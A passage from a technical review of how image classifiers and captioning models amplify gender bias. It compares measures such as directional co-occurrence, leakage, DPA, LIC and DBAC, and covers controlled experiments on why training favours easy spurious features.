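Some amplification remains after this explanation. Predictions for ovens shifted ten points towards women even though the model labelled too many people as men overall, so a general excess of men can't explain that shift. The 0.001 is also an average on the 2017 measure, in which shifts for different objects can cancel out and objects such as ovens count in the wrong direction. In the masking experiment, Wang and Russakovsky matched the thresholds to the data throughout, and the task-to-attribute score on the original pictures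 was still 0.027.

The re-examination covered only COCO, so the threshold result doesn't show whether the findings on activities in imSitu hold. The imSitu model strongly amplified the association between cooking and women, although most verbs in that dataset appear more often with men. Jia and colleagues also found amplification in the imSitu model's probabilities, before these were converted into single predictions.

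Results that depend this heavily on a threshold are also easy to manipulate. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) describes earlier work in which one model got very different fairness scores depending on design and evaluation choices, so someone could pick the choices that made it look fair. An audit that reports amplification should give the threshold and explain how the auditors chose it.

### Accuracy and fair allocation

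A classifier that makes no mistakes has zero directional amplification, because P(t̂ | a) equals P(t | a) for every group and label. The same is true in the other direction, when the model predicts the group given the label. The 2017 measure instead compares predictions with the training set, so even a perfect classifier could score slightly above or below zero if the test pictures had a different mix of people.

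However, a classifier can score zero and still be inaccurate. In the painting example, a model could miss five women who are painting and wrongly label five other women as painting. It would still predict painting for 75% of women and score zero, although it mislabeled ten of the 40 women.

Wang and Russakovsky say that reducing amplification does not conflict with accuracy, since a perfect classifier achieves both. This is less helpful when the pictures are too ambiguous for any classifier to be perfect, because correcting the over-prediction that Leino and colleagues analysed then lowers accuracy, though perhaps only slightly. In their idealised model, when the two groups are about 1.8 units of spread apart, a group that makes up 71.2% of the data gets 75.6% of the predictions. Matching the predictions to the data would then reduce accuracy by only about 0.4 percentage points.

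Amplification measures can distinguish errors that some common fairness measures treat alike. The table shows cases from the painting example where the model is right about all the men but predicts painting for too few or too many women. In each case, the model makes as few mistakes as its prediction rate allows.

| Measure | 60% of women | 75% (correct) | 90% of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in false positive rates | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
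| Difference in true positive rates | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference in accuracy | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 2017 measure | −0.044 | 0 | 0.033 |
| Attribute to task | −0.075 | 0 | 0.075 |

The false positive rate is the share of non-painters whom the model labels as painting, and the true positive rate is the share of painters it recognises. Each rate detects only one of the two errors, and the difference in accuracy is the same for both errors. The amplification scores show whether the errors weakened or strengthened the original correlation.

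Demographic parity, another common standard, requires the model to give a label at the same rate to each group. A perfect classifier in the painting example fails this test by 50 percentage points, because 75% of the women and 25% of the men are painting. To pass, a classifier would have to mislabel at least 20 of the 80 people. Parity would make little sense for recognising what is in a photograph, but it may be a reasonable aim when the label determines who gets a job or a loan.

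For such decisions, an amplification score of zero can be misleading. If a firm hired 25% of its male applicants and 10% of equally qualified female applicants, a model that reproduced those decisions exactly would score zero while continuing the discrimination. Wang and Russakovsky therefore advise using other measures to judge whether a system allocates resources fairly.

They make a similar argument about predicting crime. The training labels usually come from arrest records, which partly reflect whom the police choose to arrest. The outcome is also in the future, and two people with identical records may behave differently, whereas two identical photographs should have the same labels. A court could also offer help that changes a defendant's risk, so there is less reason to treat past correlations as a target. The COMPAS predictions show little amplification, which is unsurprising because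 the makers of COMPAS designed its scores to be calibrated within each racial group.

### Variation between training runs

A random seed, the number that starts the random number generator, determines a network's initial weights and the order of the training pictures. Training mainly rewards accuracy, so runs with different seeds usually reach similar accuracy but can differ much more in how they treat groups.

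Wang and Russakovsky demonstrated this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. They trained three types of network five times each to predict whether a person was young or had a big nose. The networks ranked consistently by accuracy, but the confidence intervals for their attribute-to-task scores overlapped, so the researchers couldn't tell which type amplified bias more. Changing the mix of people in the training data had a clearer effect. They also surveyed 48 fairness papers from major conferences and found that 25 reported results without error bars.

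Of the random choices made in training, the order of the data may affect fairness most. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks on income records and compared error rates for men and women. Across 50 runs, changing only the data order made the gap between the groups vary nearly as much as changing all the random choices, while changing only the initial weights had little effect. Predictions for under-represented groups were the least stable. The most recent training examples had so much influence that carefully ordering the data for one final pass could make the model look fairer or less fair with little change in overall accuracy. For image classifiers, *An Empirical Investigation into Benchmarking Model Multiplicity for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) found that random seeds affected group fairness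 more than the other training settings it varied.

Fixing the seed doesn't remove all the variation, because parallel processors can carry out calculations in different orders and round the results differently. In *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), Qian, Pham and colleagues trained each of 27 systems 16 times with the same seed, data and settings. One debiasing method, tested on object pictures in colour and greyscale, appeared to reduce amplification from 7.8% to 6.1% when they compared one run of each model. Across all 16 runs, it increased average amplification from 7.4% to 8.7%.

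Qian and colleagues found that amplification varied over a range of 1.4 percentage points between identical runs of an ordinary COCO classifier, with a standard deviation of 0.4. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, treats a difference between two single runs as exceeding ordinary variation only if it is more than 2.77 standard deviations. For this COCO classifier, that is about 1.1 percentage points. Variation between runs doesn't affect the threshold finding, since Wang and Russakovsky compared two thresholds on the same trained model. But a single trained model can't show how close another training run would come to the original 0.040.

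## Balanced data and captions: guessing gender from a model's outputs

In *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018) balanced COCO and imSitu so that every label appeared equally often with men and women. The outputs of models trained on the balanced data still revealed about as much extra information about gender as before, even though the 2017 co-occurrence measure would find no correlation in that data for a model to amplify.

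Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is whatever the photographs contain that nobody labelled. They give the example of children in pictures of cooking. Some invented numbers show how this could work:

| | Pictures | Pictures with a child |
|---|---|---|
| Women cooking | 100 | 60 |
| Men cooking | 100 | 30 |
| Women doing something else | 100 | 30 |
| Men doing something else | 100 | 10 |

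Cooking is perfectly balanced by gender here. But children appear in 90 of the 200 cooking pictures and 40 of the others, so a model can learn to use children to predict cooking. A model that labels every picture with a child as cooking would give that label to 90 of the 200 women and 40 of the 200 men.

### Measuring leakage

To detect this kind of effect, Wang and colleagues used leakage, which is how well a second model can guess a person's gender from labels or predictions alone. They call the second model an attacker. The procedure has four steps:

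1. Train an attacker to guess gender from the true labels, without the picture, and test it on equal numbers of men and women. Its accuracy is the dataset leakage, and 50% is chance.
2. Train another attacker on the image model's outputs. Its accuracy is the model leakage.
3. Flip true labels at random until they are only as accurate as the image model, and measure how well an attacker can guess gender from these degraded labels.
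4. Subtract the result of step 3 from the result of step 2.

The third step is there because mistakes destroy information. In COCO, plates appear more often with women, so a correct "plate" label is a clue to gender, and a model that misses half the plates loses some of that clue. If the researchers compared its outputs with perfect labels, the loss could hide any amplification. They match the two on F1, a score that combines the share of assigned labels that are correct with the share of true labels that the model finds. The result is

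Δ = λ_M(a) − λ_D(a)

where λ_M is the model leakage, λ_D is the dataset leakage and *a* is the F1 score at which they are compared.

In the cooking example, the true labels give an attacker no information about gender, so it is right 50% of the time. Given the crude model's predictions, it can guess "woman" for cooking and "man" for everything else, which is right for 90 women and 160 men, or 62.5% of the 400 people. Random errors in the true labels would leave its accuracy with those labels at 50%, so Δ is 12.5 points.

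### Results on balanced data

The image models in the main test predicted only objects or activities, not gender. The figures below are the attackers' accuracy in per cent, with the difference in points:

| Data | True labels | Degraded true labels | Model's outputs | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 67.7 | 60.5 | 70.5 | 9.9 |
| COCO, balanced | 53.2 | 52.9 | 63.2 | 10.4 |
| imSitu, original | 68.3 | 56.5 | 76.9 | 20.5 |
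| imSitu, balanced | 54.0 | 53.2 | 74.8 | 21.6 |

Balancing removed most of the gender information from the labels but left Δ almost unchanged. It also shrank the COCO training set from 22,826 pictures to 6,156, and the model's F1 score fell from 53.8 to 42.9.

The claim that balancing made no difference depends on the degraded labels. On COCO, model leakage did fall, from 70.5% to 63.2%. Without the accuracy adjustment, the gap between the model and the true labels would have grown from about 3 points to 10. The adjustment also assumes that an unbiased model would make random mistakes, but real classifiers tend to confuse similar things. Mistaking a fork for a knife still leaves a clue that the person is in a kitchen, whereas a random flip removes it. The assumption could therefore inflate Δ on the original data. It matters much less on the balanced data, where the labels contain little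 gender information for random errors to destroy.

The attackers also received yes-or-no labels for the dataset but, for the model, its raw scores for every label, before it turned these into answers. If the model scores "handbag" slightly higher for women but never high enough to report a handbag, the attacker can use the difference even though no user would see it. Some of the measured leakage may therefore be absent from the final labels.

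The choice of attacker had a modest effect in this study. When Wang and colleagues varied the attacker's size and cut its training data to as little as a quarter, its accuracy on the original COCO outputs stayed between 68.5% and 71.0%. They treat any leakage score as a lower bound, because a better attacker might detect clues that theirs missed.

### Removing gender information during training

Since balancing the labels didn't help much, Wang and colleagues tried to make the image model discard gender information. They attached a critic, a small network that tries to guess gender from the numbers inside the image model. The critic learns to guess as well as it can, while the image model learns to minimise

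L = L_task − λ × L_critic

L_task is the image model's error on objects or activities, L_critic is the critic's error, and λ sets the critic's weight. The minus sign rewards the image model for making the critic fail. This method is called adversarial training.

They compared it with hiding people in the pictures:

| Correction | COCO: Δ | COCO: F1 | imSitu: Δ | imSitu: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
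| None | 9.9 | 53.8 | 20.5 | 40.1 |
| Black out faces | 9.3 | 51.8 | 19.8 | 37.3 |
| Black out the box around each person | 5.3 | 41.8 | 10.1 | 22.8 |
| Adversarial training | 4.6 | 52.5 | 6.6 | 37.9 |
| Adversarial training on balanced data | 2.5 | 39.0 | 4.6 | 30.4 |

Blacking out faces barely helped, so most of the clues to gender were elsewhere. Blacking out the whole box removed many of them but also hid the objects people were holding. Adversarial training more than halved Δ for a much smaller loss of accuracy, though the attacker still guessed gender correctly 64.9% of the time on COCO.

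The team also tested the 2017 correction on a model that predicted gender and objects together. The correction left Δ at about 13 points, while adversarial training reduced it to 4.8. The correction changes only the final answers, so it has little effect on clues to gender spread across all the object scores.

To see what the method removes, the researchers trained a version that hides parts of the picture itself. It covered only the face or clothing in some pictures and the whole person in others, but usually left objects such as frisbees and skis visible. This version was less effective, with a Δ of 8.0 on COCO.

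### Combinations of labels

Even after a dataset is balanced, unlabelled objects can carry information about gender, and so can combinations of labels. Suppose 40 women and 10 men appear with both a laptop and a mug, 10 women and 40 men with only a laptop, and another 10 women and 40 men with only a mug. Laptops and mugs each appear with 50 women and 50 men, but 80% of the people with both are women.

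Most photographs have several labels, as do 78.8% of those in COCO. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao and colleagues found combinations of labels in imSitu that skew toward one gender even though each label alone skews toward the other. "Unloading" and "indoors" each appear more often with men, but unloading indoors appears more often with women. The men are mostly unloading packages outside, and the women are unloading laundry or dishes.

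Their measure extends the 2017 bias score from single labels to every set of labels *m*:

X = (1/|M|) Σ_g Σ_m |b̃(m, g) − b*(m, g)|

M is the collection of label sets, b* is a group's share of the training pictures with a given label set, and b̃ is its share in the predictions. As in the 2017 measure, a group counts for a label set only if it has more than an even share in training, but this measure takes the absolute value of each change so that increases and decreases cannot cancel out. Zhao and colleagues also give directional versions and report how much the changes vary between label sets.

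The first test of the new measure used handwritten digits. The ten digits were divided into two groups, and some corner pixels were turned white. Images with any given corner white were split evenly between the groups, but 80% of the images with one particular pair of corners white came from one group. In the trained model's predictions, this share rose to 92%. The single-label measures gave zero, and the new one gave 9.2 points.

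They then balanced COCO and imSitu by repeating pictures until each single label was within 2.5 points of an even split. The average absolute change, in percentage points, was:

| Data | Single labels | All sets of labels |
|---|---|---|
| COCO | 5.5 | 21.9 |
| imSitu | 1.3 | 9.4 |

These figures show that predictions for combinations were much further from the training data than predictions for single labels. They are weaker evidence of amplification, because absolute values count weakened and strengthened correlations alike. Zhao and colleagues also report the signed averages, which were −16.3 for COCO and −2.4 for imSitu. Combined with the absolute averages, these imply about 2.8 points of strengthening and 19.1 points of weakening per set on COCO, and 3.5 and 5.9 on imSitu. In both datasets, most of the movement was therefore away from the original skew.

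Zhao and colleagues argue that a weakened correlation can also do harm. Women are slightly over half of the people typing in imSitu, and a model that predicts too few of them would reinforce a different stereotype. This is a reasonable case for counting both weakened and strengthened correlations, but the result then measures distortion in either direction. Chance also raises the score, because a set of labels counts even if it appears only once with a group in the training and test pictures, and taking absolute values makes random differences add up instead of cancelling.

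The measure did reveal side effects of some corrections. Adversarial training raised the score for sets of labels from 14.5 to 17.1 on unbalanced COCO and from 37.5 to 38.7 on imSitu. On imSitu, the influence of activities and locations on the predicted gender also rose, from 20.6 to 28.1. Unlike the networks in the main leakage test, these had to predict gender as well as the other labels. An adversary that hides signs of gender may make such a network rely more on context to predict gender.

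### Leakage with a direction

An attacker can show that a model's outputs contain clues to gender, but not whether the person's gender influenced the labels or the labels influenced the predicted gender. At NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference, Tokas and colleagues presented Directional Predictability Amplification (DPA), a measure that separates these two effects.

For the influence of gender on labels, the second model always starts from the person's true gender. It first learns to predict the true labels, and its success is Ψ_D. It then learns to predict the image model's labels, and its success is Ψ_M. The score is

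DPA = (Ψ_M − Ψ_D) / (Ψ_M + Ψ_D)

For the other direction, the second model uses the true labels to predict first the true gender and then the image model's guess. The measure is directional because both predictions use the same input, as in the directional co-occurrence measure. As in the original leakage test, the researchers flip some true answers at random so that they are only as accurate as the image model's.

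Neither Ψ can be negative, so their difference can't be larger than their sum, and DPA always lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by the sum also reduces the effect of a weak second model. If a good second model gives Ψ_M = 0.6 and Ψ_D = 0.4, the plain difference and DPA are both 0.2. If a weaker one gives half of each value, the difference falls to 0.1, but DPA is still 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. This works only if the weakness lowers both values in the same proportion. When Tokas and colleagues varied the size of the second model on artificial data and on imSitu, DPA changed much less than a version that used the plain difference.

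The division also makes the score depend on the starting level. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a DPA of 0.03, while a rise from 0 to 0.05 gives 1. Tokas and colleagues prefer this because they consider it worse to introduce bias into unbiased data than to add a little to data that is already biased. But even a rise too small to matter gives the maximum score if it starts from exactly zero.

They tested DPA in the COCO experiment described earlier, where hiding the people made a network rely more on the surroundings to guess gender. These are the scores for the influence of objects on predicted gender, with the older leakage measure for comparison:

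| Data and measure | Original | Part of person masked | Whole person masked | Whole box masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced, DPA | −0.015 | 0.137 | 0.602 | 0.809 |
| Unbalanced, leakage | 0.037 | 0.072 | 0.094 | 0.027 |
| Balanced, DPA | 0.023 | 0.028 | 0.038 | 0.104 |
| Balanced, leakage | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

DPA rises at every step on both datasets. On the balanced dataset, the network increasingly uses objects outside the label list, such as skis and ski poles.

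The last row is hard to reconcile with the original leakage study. Wang and colleagues found 10 points of amplification on a balanced subset of COCO, while Tokas and colleagues found almost none on another. Both subsets had 3,078 men and 3,078 women. The two teams used different image networks and different attackers, so the cause of the difference can't be determined from these figures. A leakage score therefore seems difficult to interpret without considering the set-up that produced it.

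In a test with a known cause, Tokas and colleagues took equal numbers of pictures of men and women with and without a sink. They then planted a clue by giving one pixel a fixed value more often in pictures of men with sinks and women without them. As they increased the difference in frequency from 5 to 20 percentage points, DPA rose steadily from 0.083 to 0.138, while the older leakage measure stayed at zero.

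imSitu lacks the outlines needed for masking, so there they ranked nine networks by how strongly an internal representation of gender affected the predicted activities. DPA gave the same order on balanced data and swapped only two neighbouring networks on unbalanced data. The directional co-occurrence measure gave all nine a zero on the balanced data. However, the DPA scores were tiny, from −0.0015 to 0.0033 on the unbalanced data, so the test supports the ranking more than it shows any sizeable amplification. DPA also gives one total for all labels, in which a stronger association with cooking can cancel a weaker one with gardening.

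### Captions without the gender words

A caption can reveal gender through any of its words, including ones outside a fixed list of objects. Its meaning also depends on grammar. "He has a ball" and "he does not have a ball" mention the same gender and object but have opposite meanings. *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia, 2022) adapts leakage to measure amplification in whole sentences.

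They first replace words such as "woman", "man" and "her" with a neutral marker. A second model then reads the rest of each caption and guesses the person's gender. Hirota and colleagues train one such model on captions written by people and another on captions written by the captioning model. Each correct guess counts in proportion to the second model's confidence in it. With no clues, the second model would be right half the time with 50% confidence, so the score would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, or 25 on their scale. They call the difference between the two scores Leakage for Image Captioning, or LIC:

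LIC = LIC_M − LIC_D

M stands for the model's captions and D for the human ones. People use a wider vocabulary than captioning models, and their rarer words can give the second model extra clues. So in the human captions, the researchers replace every word that the captioning model never uses with an unknown-word marker.

They tested nine captioning models on COCO, and all of them scored above zero. Four of them show how LIC relates to outright mistakes about gender:

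| Captioning model | Wrong gender words (%) | Model's captions | Human captions | LIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIC | 14.3 | 43.2 | 39.5 | 3.7 |
| OSCAR | 1.4 | 48.5 | 39.3 | 9.2 |
| NIC+ | 12.9 | 46.7 | 39.5 | 7.2 |
| NIC+ with Equalizer | 7.7 | 51.3 | 39.5 | 11.8 |

The last two rows compare the same model with and without Equalizer, the correction that added a bikini to a caption in Wang and Russakovsky's example. Equalizer reduced the share of wrong gender words from 12.9% to 7.7%, but it made gender easier to guess from the rest of the caption. Hirota and colleagues suggest that once the model predicts a gender, it adds words that often go with that gender, even if the picture does not support them.

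They also hid parts of the pictures. Hiding the object most strongly associated with gender reduced OSCAR's leakage only from 48.5 to 46.2, while hiding the person reduced it to 39.7. Hiding both reduced it to 39.0, still well above 25. They conclude that the language part of the model is a major source of bias. That is plausible, but the rest of the scene was still visible, and a baseball field is a clue to gender even without a player or bat.

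LIC scores depend noticeably on the second model. NIC scored 3.7 when that model was a language network trained from scratch, 1.9 when it was BERT, a ready-made language model, and −0.8 when the researchers trained BERT further on the captions. NIC therefore appears to either amplify bias or slightly reduce it, depending on which second model an auditor chooses. Equalizer had the highest score with all three.

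### Direction in captions

LIC cannot show where an association started. If a captioning model writes "a woman is holding a knife", it may have recognized the knife and wrongly labeled the person a woman, or recognized the woman and wrongly labeled the object a knife. Nair, Tokas and Kerner use this hypothetical example in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* because the two mistakes need different remedies. They would add training pictures of men with knives to correct the first, and pictures of women with other objects to correct the second.

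Their measure, Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC), hides different words for each direction. For the influence of gender on objects, it hides the gender words and has a second model guess gender from the rest. For the influence of objects on gender, it hides the object words and has the second model guess the objects. The first score is

DBAC = (ω_M − ω_H) / (ω_M + ω_H)

ω = Q × P(t) / P(a)

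M stands for the model's captions and H for the human ones. Q is the second model's success, P(t) is how often the object appears in those captions, and P(a) is how common the gender is. P(t) and P(a) come from Bayes' theorem and convert a guess about gender given an object into an estimate of how likely the object is given the gender. Dividing by the sum keeps the result between −1 and 1, as in DPA.

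DBAC also matches vocabularies differently from LIC. LIC's method can turn both "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" into "changing" followed by the unknown-word marker, which erases a clue to gender. DBAC instead substitutes the closest word that the captioning model uses, such as "wheel" for "tire".

Researchers tested whether the measure responds to language by using human captions with equal numbers of men and women for each object but skewed verbs. For instance, men were more often lying on beds and women more often sitting on them. As the skew grew from 30:20 to 45:5, the second model's success at guessing gender in DBAC rose from 0.64 to 0.89. Measures that count only gender and object words stayed at 0.50, which is chance.

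Nair and his co-authors then scored 13 captioning models, ten of them trained on COCO. The influence of objects on gender was stronger than in the human captions for eight models, by up to 0.27. The influence of gender on objects was weaker for all 13, with scores from −0.09 to −0.76. Equalizer again had mixed results. Its score for objects influencing gender was slightly lower than plain NIC's (0.26 against 0.27), but its score for gender influencing objects was much higher (−0.09 against −0.44).

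The negative scores are hard to reconcile with the LIC results, which were also calculated with the gender words hidden and showed amplification in every model covered. DBAC's formula may explain the difference. If a captioning model mentions an object half as often as people do, for men and women alike, and gender is just as easy to guess, ω falls by half and DBAC is (0.5 − 1) / (0.5 + 1) = −0.33. That score would indicate a large reduction in bias, even though the model differs from people only in mentioning the object less often.

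DBAC varied much less than LIC when the researchers changed the second model's language network. For gender, the relative variation was 84% lower across six networks trained from scratch and 70% lower across four ready-made ones. But they calculated these figures separately for each kind of network, and the sign of the DBAC score changes between the two kinds for six of the 13 captioning models. Florence, for example, scores between −0.06 and −0.19 with the networks trained from scratch and between 0.08 and 0.12 with the ready-made ones. The paper also gives BLIP two different scores for the same language network, 0.10 in its main results and −0.10 in its fuller list. DBAC's scores for individual models therefore need checking before anyone uses them to choose a remedy.

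### When a correct guess matters

All these measures treat guessable gender as a sign of bias. Hirota and colleagues state the assumption that an unbiased set of captions should show no differences in how the groups are represented. But photographs of men and women do differ. If a captioning model mentions beards more often than human writers do, its captions make gender easier to guess, and LIC rises even if every beard mentioned is in the picture. The extra detail may help a blind person using the captions. Mentioning a bikini that isn't in the picture can raise the score in the same way. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to compare the words that reveal gender with the picture.

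A low LIC score can also hide serious mistakes. LIC removes the gender words, so calling a woman "a man" does not worsen a captioning model's score. Of the nine models, NIC had the lowest LIC score but the most wrong gender words, while OSCAR had the fewest wrong gender words despite having one of the highest scores. An audit of captions therefore needs to count wrong gender words as well as measure leakage.

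### Examples in the prompt

Newer vision-language models let users put a few pictures with sample captions in the prompt, and the model follows the pattern without further training. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested how these examples affect mistakes about gender. They gave six openly available models up to eight examples showing only men, only women or an even mix. They compared each model with and without examples, so the results measure the effect of the examples but do not compare the model with its training data.

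The effect was largest when the models had to choose a pronoun. In one test, the researchers gave the model a picture of two people and the start of a phrase, such as "the doctor and", then compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. After eight examples with men, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5% of women, compared with 9.7% after eight examples with women. Phi-3.5 was wrong for 67.5% of men after examples with women and 9.4% after examples with men. In both cases, the examples mostly reduced accuracy for the gender they left out.

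The effect was much smaller in captions. The largest difference was for Phi-3.5, which used the wrong gender for 2.25% of women after examples with men and 0.79% after examples with women. Captions that said only "person" counted as correct. Even with an equal mix of examples, Phi-3.5's error rates for men and women differed by 0.75 percentage points, compared with 0.09 without examples. Qwen3-VL made so few mistakes that the examples had no clear effect. When three of the models answered questions about pictures, changing the gender of the people in the examples altered the gap by at most 1.82 points, probably because the answers seldom needed gendered words.

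Developers often automatically choose the examples most similar to the new picture. In this study, the examples came from a collection of 538 men and 267 women, so most of those chosen showed men. For Phi-3.5, the resulting gap was at least as large as with examples that showed only men. Choosing from a balanced collection helped only partly, since the most similar pictures could still be mostly of one gender.

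Xiang and colleagues also tried replacing the example photographs with generated pictures while keeping their captions. Among captions that mentioned gender, this reduced the gap for most of the four models they tested. The gap fell most for Phi-3.5 with eight examples of women, from 2.53 points to 1.63. Most other changes were below half a point. Most models also mentioned gender less often.

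## Controlled experiments on why classifiers amplify

Photographs of people contain many correlations at once, so it is hard to tell why a model has amplified one of them. Hall and colleagues avoided this problem by inverting the colours of some small pictures of clothing, animals and objects, and treating the inverted and normal pictures as two groups. This let them set the correlation between group and label exactly, then change one part of the training at a time.

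### Groups made by inverting colours

The pictures came from Fashion MNIST, a collection of clothing images, and from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 10 and 100 classes of objects and animals. Hall and colleagues created a two-label task by randomly labeling half the classes positive and half negative. They repeated this with 20 random divisions and averaged the results. The networks learned to predict the label and received no information about the group except what was visible in the images.

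A parameter, ε, sets the strength of the correlation. The researchers inverted positive pictures at a rate of ½ − ε and negative pictures at a rate of ½ + ε. With 1,000 pictures of each label and ε = 0.3, the rates are 20% and 80%:

| | Normal colours | Inverted colours |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 800 | 200 |
| Negative | 200 | 800 |

A network that classified pictures by colour alone would be right 80% of the time. It would label every inverted picture negative, although only 80% of them are. On the directional attribute-to-task measure, which Hall and colleagues used throughout, this network scores 0.2. In general, the highest possible score is ½ − ε, because a stronger correlation leaves less room for amplification. An overall excess of one label, which explained most of the 2017 COCO result, cancels out in this design because the groups and labels are the same size.

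On Fashion MNIST, amplification was zero at ε = 0, where there was no correlation to strengthen, and at ε = 0.5, where the correlation was already perfect. In between, it mostly grew with ε until the correlation was nearly perfect, even though the maximum possible amplification was shrinking. CIFAR-100 gave a similar curve with an earlier peak, but amplification was negative at ε = 0.5. Hall and colleagues suggest this was because the network sometimes failed to detect that a picture was inverted. In a preliminary test, a network trained to detect inversion was right for every Fashion MNIST picture but only 96% of CIFAR-100 pictures.

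### Easy clues and early training

Amplification changed greatly during training. On CIFAR-100 with ε = 0.3, it was strongest early on and then gradually declined. The networks quickly became accurate on the common combinations, such as inverted negatives, while their accuracy on the rare ones, such as inverted positives, started very low and rose slowly.

Hall and colleagues think this happens because inversion is easier to recognise than the object. Relying on inversion reduces errors fastest at first, but it gives the wrong answer for 20% of the pictures, so the network gradually makes more use of the objects. To test this, they swapped the tasks, so that the network had to predict whether a picture was inverted and the object determined the group. Early training then weakened the correlation instead of strengthening it.

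They also varied the difficulty directly by blending two CIFAR-10 pictures, one that determined the label and one that determined the group:

I = η × I_group + (1 − η) × I_class

At η = 0.2, for example, an aeroplane might be clearly visible with a faint bird over it. The networks weakened the correlation when the group picture was faint. The score began to rise once η passed 0.5 and became positive at higher values. The masking experiment on COCO fits this pattern, since the influence of gender on the predicted objects fell below zero when Wang and Russakovsky hid the people.

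Amplification also rose slightly late in training, each time the researchers reduced the learning rate, which controls the size of the updates to the network. Overfitting, which Jia and colleagues suspected as a cause of amplification on imSitu, could explain these rises, but this experiment did not isolate its effect.

### Capacity, data and overconfidence

Hall and colleagues varied the capacity of their CIFAR-100 networks in three tests, using 8 to 110 layers, 4 to 64 channels in the first layer, and weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.01. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so more of it means less capacity. In all three tests, amplification was lowest at a middle capacity and higher on either side.

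The proposed cause of amplification differs between small and large networks. A small network can extract only simple features, so it relies on whether the picture is inverted. A large network can recognise both the object and the inversion, and it can use the inversion to become more confident. If this raises its confidence in a correct answer from 90% to 95%, the loss for that picture falls from 0.105 to 0.051, so training reinforces the use of inversion even though the answer stays the same.

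Accuracy was highest at a weight decay of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at a stronger weight decay of 0.00052. Accuracy also kept improving with depth and width, so a developer who chose the most accurate network could end up with one that had more capacity than the one that amplified least.

To test the effect of data size, Hall and colleagues trained networks on between 10% and 100% of CIFAR-100, keeping the total number of updates the same. Beyond a certain size, more data reduced amplification, which they attribute to a more accurate model of the data. But the smallest training sets also produced less amplification. They attribute this to overfitting, with the networks learning accidental patterns in the few pictures they had instead of the correlation between inversion and label. These networks also had low accuracy, so their low amplification isn't a reason to use less data.

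Hall and colleagues also looked at overconfidence. If a network is 90% confident about 100 pictures but right about only 80 of them, its confidence is ten points too high. The expected calibration error averages the size of such gaps. Larger networks tended to be both more overconfident and more prone to amplification, which fits the explanation for large networks. But among small networks, amplification fell as overconfidence rose. As the training set shrank, overconfidence kept rising while amplification rose and then fell. They call the relation weak, and these results don't show that overconfidence causes amplification.

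### Why training favours the easy clue

Later theory supports the account of early training. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed a two-layer network given a hard clue and an easy one. The hard clue is whether two binary inputs differ, and it is always right. The easy clue is a third input that matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of the examples. They proved that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, learns the easy clue first and exponentially fast. The network then classifies most examples correctly and confidently, so those examples change it little, and learning of the hard clue almost stops.

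The full proof covers only an extreme correlation, in which λ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. Accuracy then approaches 100% where the easy clue is right and 0% where it is wrong. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations of weaker correlations, the network eventually learned the hard clue but kept the easy one in separate neurons.

Their simplified model of a single neuron also shows how a reasonable level of confidence can produce amplification. Without the hard clue, the easy clue's influence settles where

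log((1 − λ) / λ)

equals the network's score for it, which corresponds to a confidence of 1 − λ. If the clue is right 80% of the time, the network is 80% confident in it. But when it has to give a single answer, it follows the clue every time, like the colour-only network above.

How long a classifier relies on the easy clue may depend on the training method. In an artificial test in *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), models trained with SGD and with Adam, another common method, both learned a misleading clue early, but the SGD models retained it while the Adam models soon forgot it. *Bias in Motion* (2024) also derives an early phase in which a classifier follows the misleading clue before turning to the correct one.

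Having few examples can also delay learning. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split the training loss into a large part from the majority and a small part from the minority. They proved that, for nearly all possible weights, training on the whole dataset moves the network in a direction that also improves it for the majority. The minority has a noticeable effect only near the few weight settings where the majority's part of the loss has levelled off, and progress there is slow.

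They measured the delay on CIFAR-10 by removing most pictures of one class and keeping all 5,000 of every other class. The table shows how much extra training the networks needed before they recognised 90% of the reduced class, as a percentage of the time they took to reach 90% accuracy overall:

| Network | 1% of the class kept | 10% kept | 30% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 (small) | 450 | 275 | 166 | 0 |
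| ResNet-18 | 292 | 164 | 113 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 (large) | 145 | 90 | 64 | 0 |

If a ResNet-18 reached 90% accuracy overall after 20 passes through the data, it would need about 58 more to reach the same accuracy on a class with only 50 pictures. Bachoc and colleagues recommend larger networks and longer training. However, these figures are for accuracy on the training pictures, and a large network can memorise 50 pictures without learning to recognise new ones.

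### Many weak features

Amplification can also occur when both labels are equally common. Leino and colleagues, whose formula for unavoidable over-prediction appeared earlier, also found an avoidable form. They measured it as

B = E[h(x) − y]

where h(x) is the predicted label, y is the true one, and both are 0 or 1. B is therefore the predicted share of label 1 minus its true share, with no separate protected attribute.

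One experiment used artificial data in which each label had one reliable feature, but label 1 also had many weak ones. The weak features' averages differed between the labels by as much as the reliable features' did, but their values varied more from example to example. A feature's ideal weight is the difference between its averages for the two labels, divided by its variance. A weak feature with a variance of 10 should therefore get a tenth of the weight of a reliable one with the same difference and a variance of 1. With too little data, stochastic gradient descent gave the weak features too much weight. Since nearly all of them pointed towards label 1, random variation in them led the classifier to assign that label to too many examples. In one test with 1,000 weak features, it over-predicted label 1 by 24.1 percentage points. The effect shrank with more training data, which is consistent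 with Hall and colleagues' results for larger training sets.

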